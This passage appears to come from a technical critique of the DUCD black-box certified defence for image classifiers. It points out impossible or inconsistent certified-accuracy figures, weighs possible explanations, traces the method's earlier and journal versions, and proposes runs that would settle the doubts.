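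The black-box baseline, ZO-AE-DS, is an earlier defence that also needs only queries. Its certified accuracy is 12.92% at radius 0.25 and 10.55% at radius 3.00. A classifier that gave nearly every image the same label would also have a nearly flat accuracy of about 10%. DUCD's gain of more than 20 percentage points is therefore over a baseline that barely worked in this test.

The results also have smaller inconsistencies. With 500 images, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but most are not. Averaging over many repeated runs could produce such values, but Li and colleagues don't mention repeated runs. WUCD's certified accuracy under l1 rises from 36.14% at radius 1.75 to 39.90% at radius 2.00, which is impossible because any image certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one. The reported area under the certified accuracy curve was calculated using the 39.90%,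 so the error is not just a misprint in the table.

### Units, normalisation and procedure

Normalised inputs could explain much of the l2 table. If the noise levels and radii refer to colour values divided by their standard deviation of about 0.25, radii of 1.00 and 3.00 in the table are 0.25 and 0.75 on the ordinary scale. Cohen and colleagues certified 61% and 32% of images at 0.25 and 0.75, so the baseline's 45.40% and 26.17% would be unremarkable. An error probability of 0.01 would raise the cap of 2.92, but normalisation would not, because it rescales the noise and the radius together.

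Normalisation would not make the l-infinity results possible. It would raise the limit in the grey-image argument from 0.5 to about 2, but Li and colleagues report 31.09% certified accuracy at 2.25. Some programs divide by about 0.2, which would raise the limit to 2.5, but the certified accuracy at 2.75 is still 26.50%. Measuring radii on the 0 to 255 colour scale would make them small enough to be possible, but would not explain why the l2 and l-infinity rows are nearly equal.

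The denominator could also differ. Li and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a percentage "of correctly classified data", which could exclude images the classifier got wrong. Cohen and colleagues' network with σ = 1 classifies 47% of images correctly, so excluding the rest would raise its certified accuracy at radius 1.00 from 22% to 22/47, or about 47%, close to the baseline's 45.40%. At radius 2.25, it would rise from 4% to only about 9%, far below the baseline's 31.16%.

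The method of calculation seems a more likely explanation for the l-infinity rows. The paper writes the certified radius for any norm in the same form as Cohen and colleagues' formula, which gives an l2 radius. A program that used this formula for every norm would produce nearly identical rows, with small differences from random sampling.

The paper also describes a numerical search for the certified radius. The search stretches a perturbation until it reaches the edge of the region that the vote can certify, then uses particle swarm optimisation to try other directions and look for the shortest such perturbation in the chosen norm. The length of the shortest one it finds becomes the certified radius, so if the search misses a shorter one, the radius is too large.

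Under Gaussian noise, the edge of the region is a sphere. If its l2 radius is 1, a perturbation that reaches the edge by changing a single colour value has length 1 in all three norms. One that reaches it by changing all 3,072 values equally has an l-infinity length of only 0.018, which is the correct l-infinity radius. A search limited to single-value changes would report an l-infinity radius of 1, about 55 times too large. An attack that misses the shortest perturbation only overstates robustness, but a certification program that misses it issues false guarantees.

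The comparison of DUCD's radii with those of ordinary smoothing raises the same concern. Li and colleagues say that DUCD's radius is consistently larger for the same top-class probability. If both methods used Gaussian noise of the same strength and had the same two vote probabilities, DUCD's radius could not be both larger and valid, because Cohen and colleagues' formula already gives the largest l2 radius that can be certified.

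Without the program, nobody can tell which of these explanations is right, or whether several apply at once.

### Earlier and later versions

The pattern in the l-infinity rows also appeared in NBCD, a predecessor of DUCD that Li, Chen and colleagues described in a Chinese-language paper, *基于随机平滑的通用黑盒认证防御* (March 2024). NBCD's l-infinity results were already close to its l2 results. Its surrogate learned from images made by a generator network, so the defender needed no photographs. The paper included no tests with adversarial attacks.

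Parts of the DUCD paper still call the method NBCD. They also repeat the earlier paper's gains over ordinary smoothing of 6.33%, 3.50% and 1.81% for l1, l2 and l-infinity, but the gains calculated from the areas in the DUCD paper are about 5.3%, 1.6% and 0.2%.

The journal version, *Privacy-Preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-Box Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues), appeared in September 2025. Its abstract still claims that DUCD beats existing black-box defences and matches the accuracy of white-box ones. All the figures above come from the 2024 version, so anyone citing them should first compare them with the journal's tables. Neither version appears to have public code.

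### Runs that would settle the doubts

Most of the doubts would take little computation to resolve for someone with the trained networks:

1. **Classify the grey image.** Run the smoothed classifier on it with 100,000 noisy copies. Every image with a claimed l-infinity radius above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale must have the same label as the grey image.
2. **Certify a classifier with a known answer.** Use one that looks only at the average of all the colour values. Its true l-infinity radius is 1/55.4 of its l2 radius, so a program that reports nearly equal radii is wrong.
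3. **Repeat the l2 certificates with Cohen and colleagues' published procedure.** Use the same base networks, the full test set, 100,000 copies per image and an error probability of 0.001. Report each noise level separately, along with clean accuracy and the scale of the inputs.
4. **Attack the smoothed surrogate directly.** Run AutoPGD and ACG with the SmoothAdv objective and 1, 20 and 128 noisy copies per step, then repeat with more steps and restarts. At the speed estimated earlier, 100 steps with 128 copies on 500 images would take under an hour per run.
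5. **Separate transfer from robustness.** Make adversarial images on the original network and on each surrogate, then test every set on every smoothed classifier. If the CIFAR-10.1 surrogate resists only images made on other networks, its low ASR comes from poor transfer.
6. **Give HopSkipJump a fair chance.** Report its success at several query budgets and the number of noisy copies per query, and run PopSkipJump alongside it.
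7. **Compare attacks and certificates image by image.** Apply the earlier checks on distance, norm and fresh noise to each success, then see whether it lies inside the certified radius.
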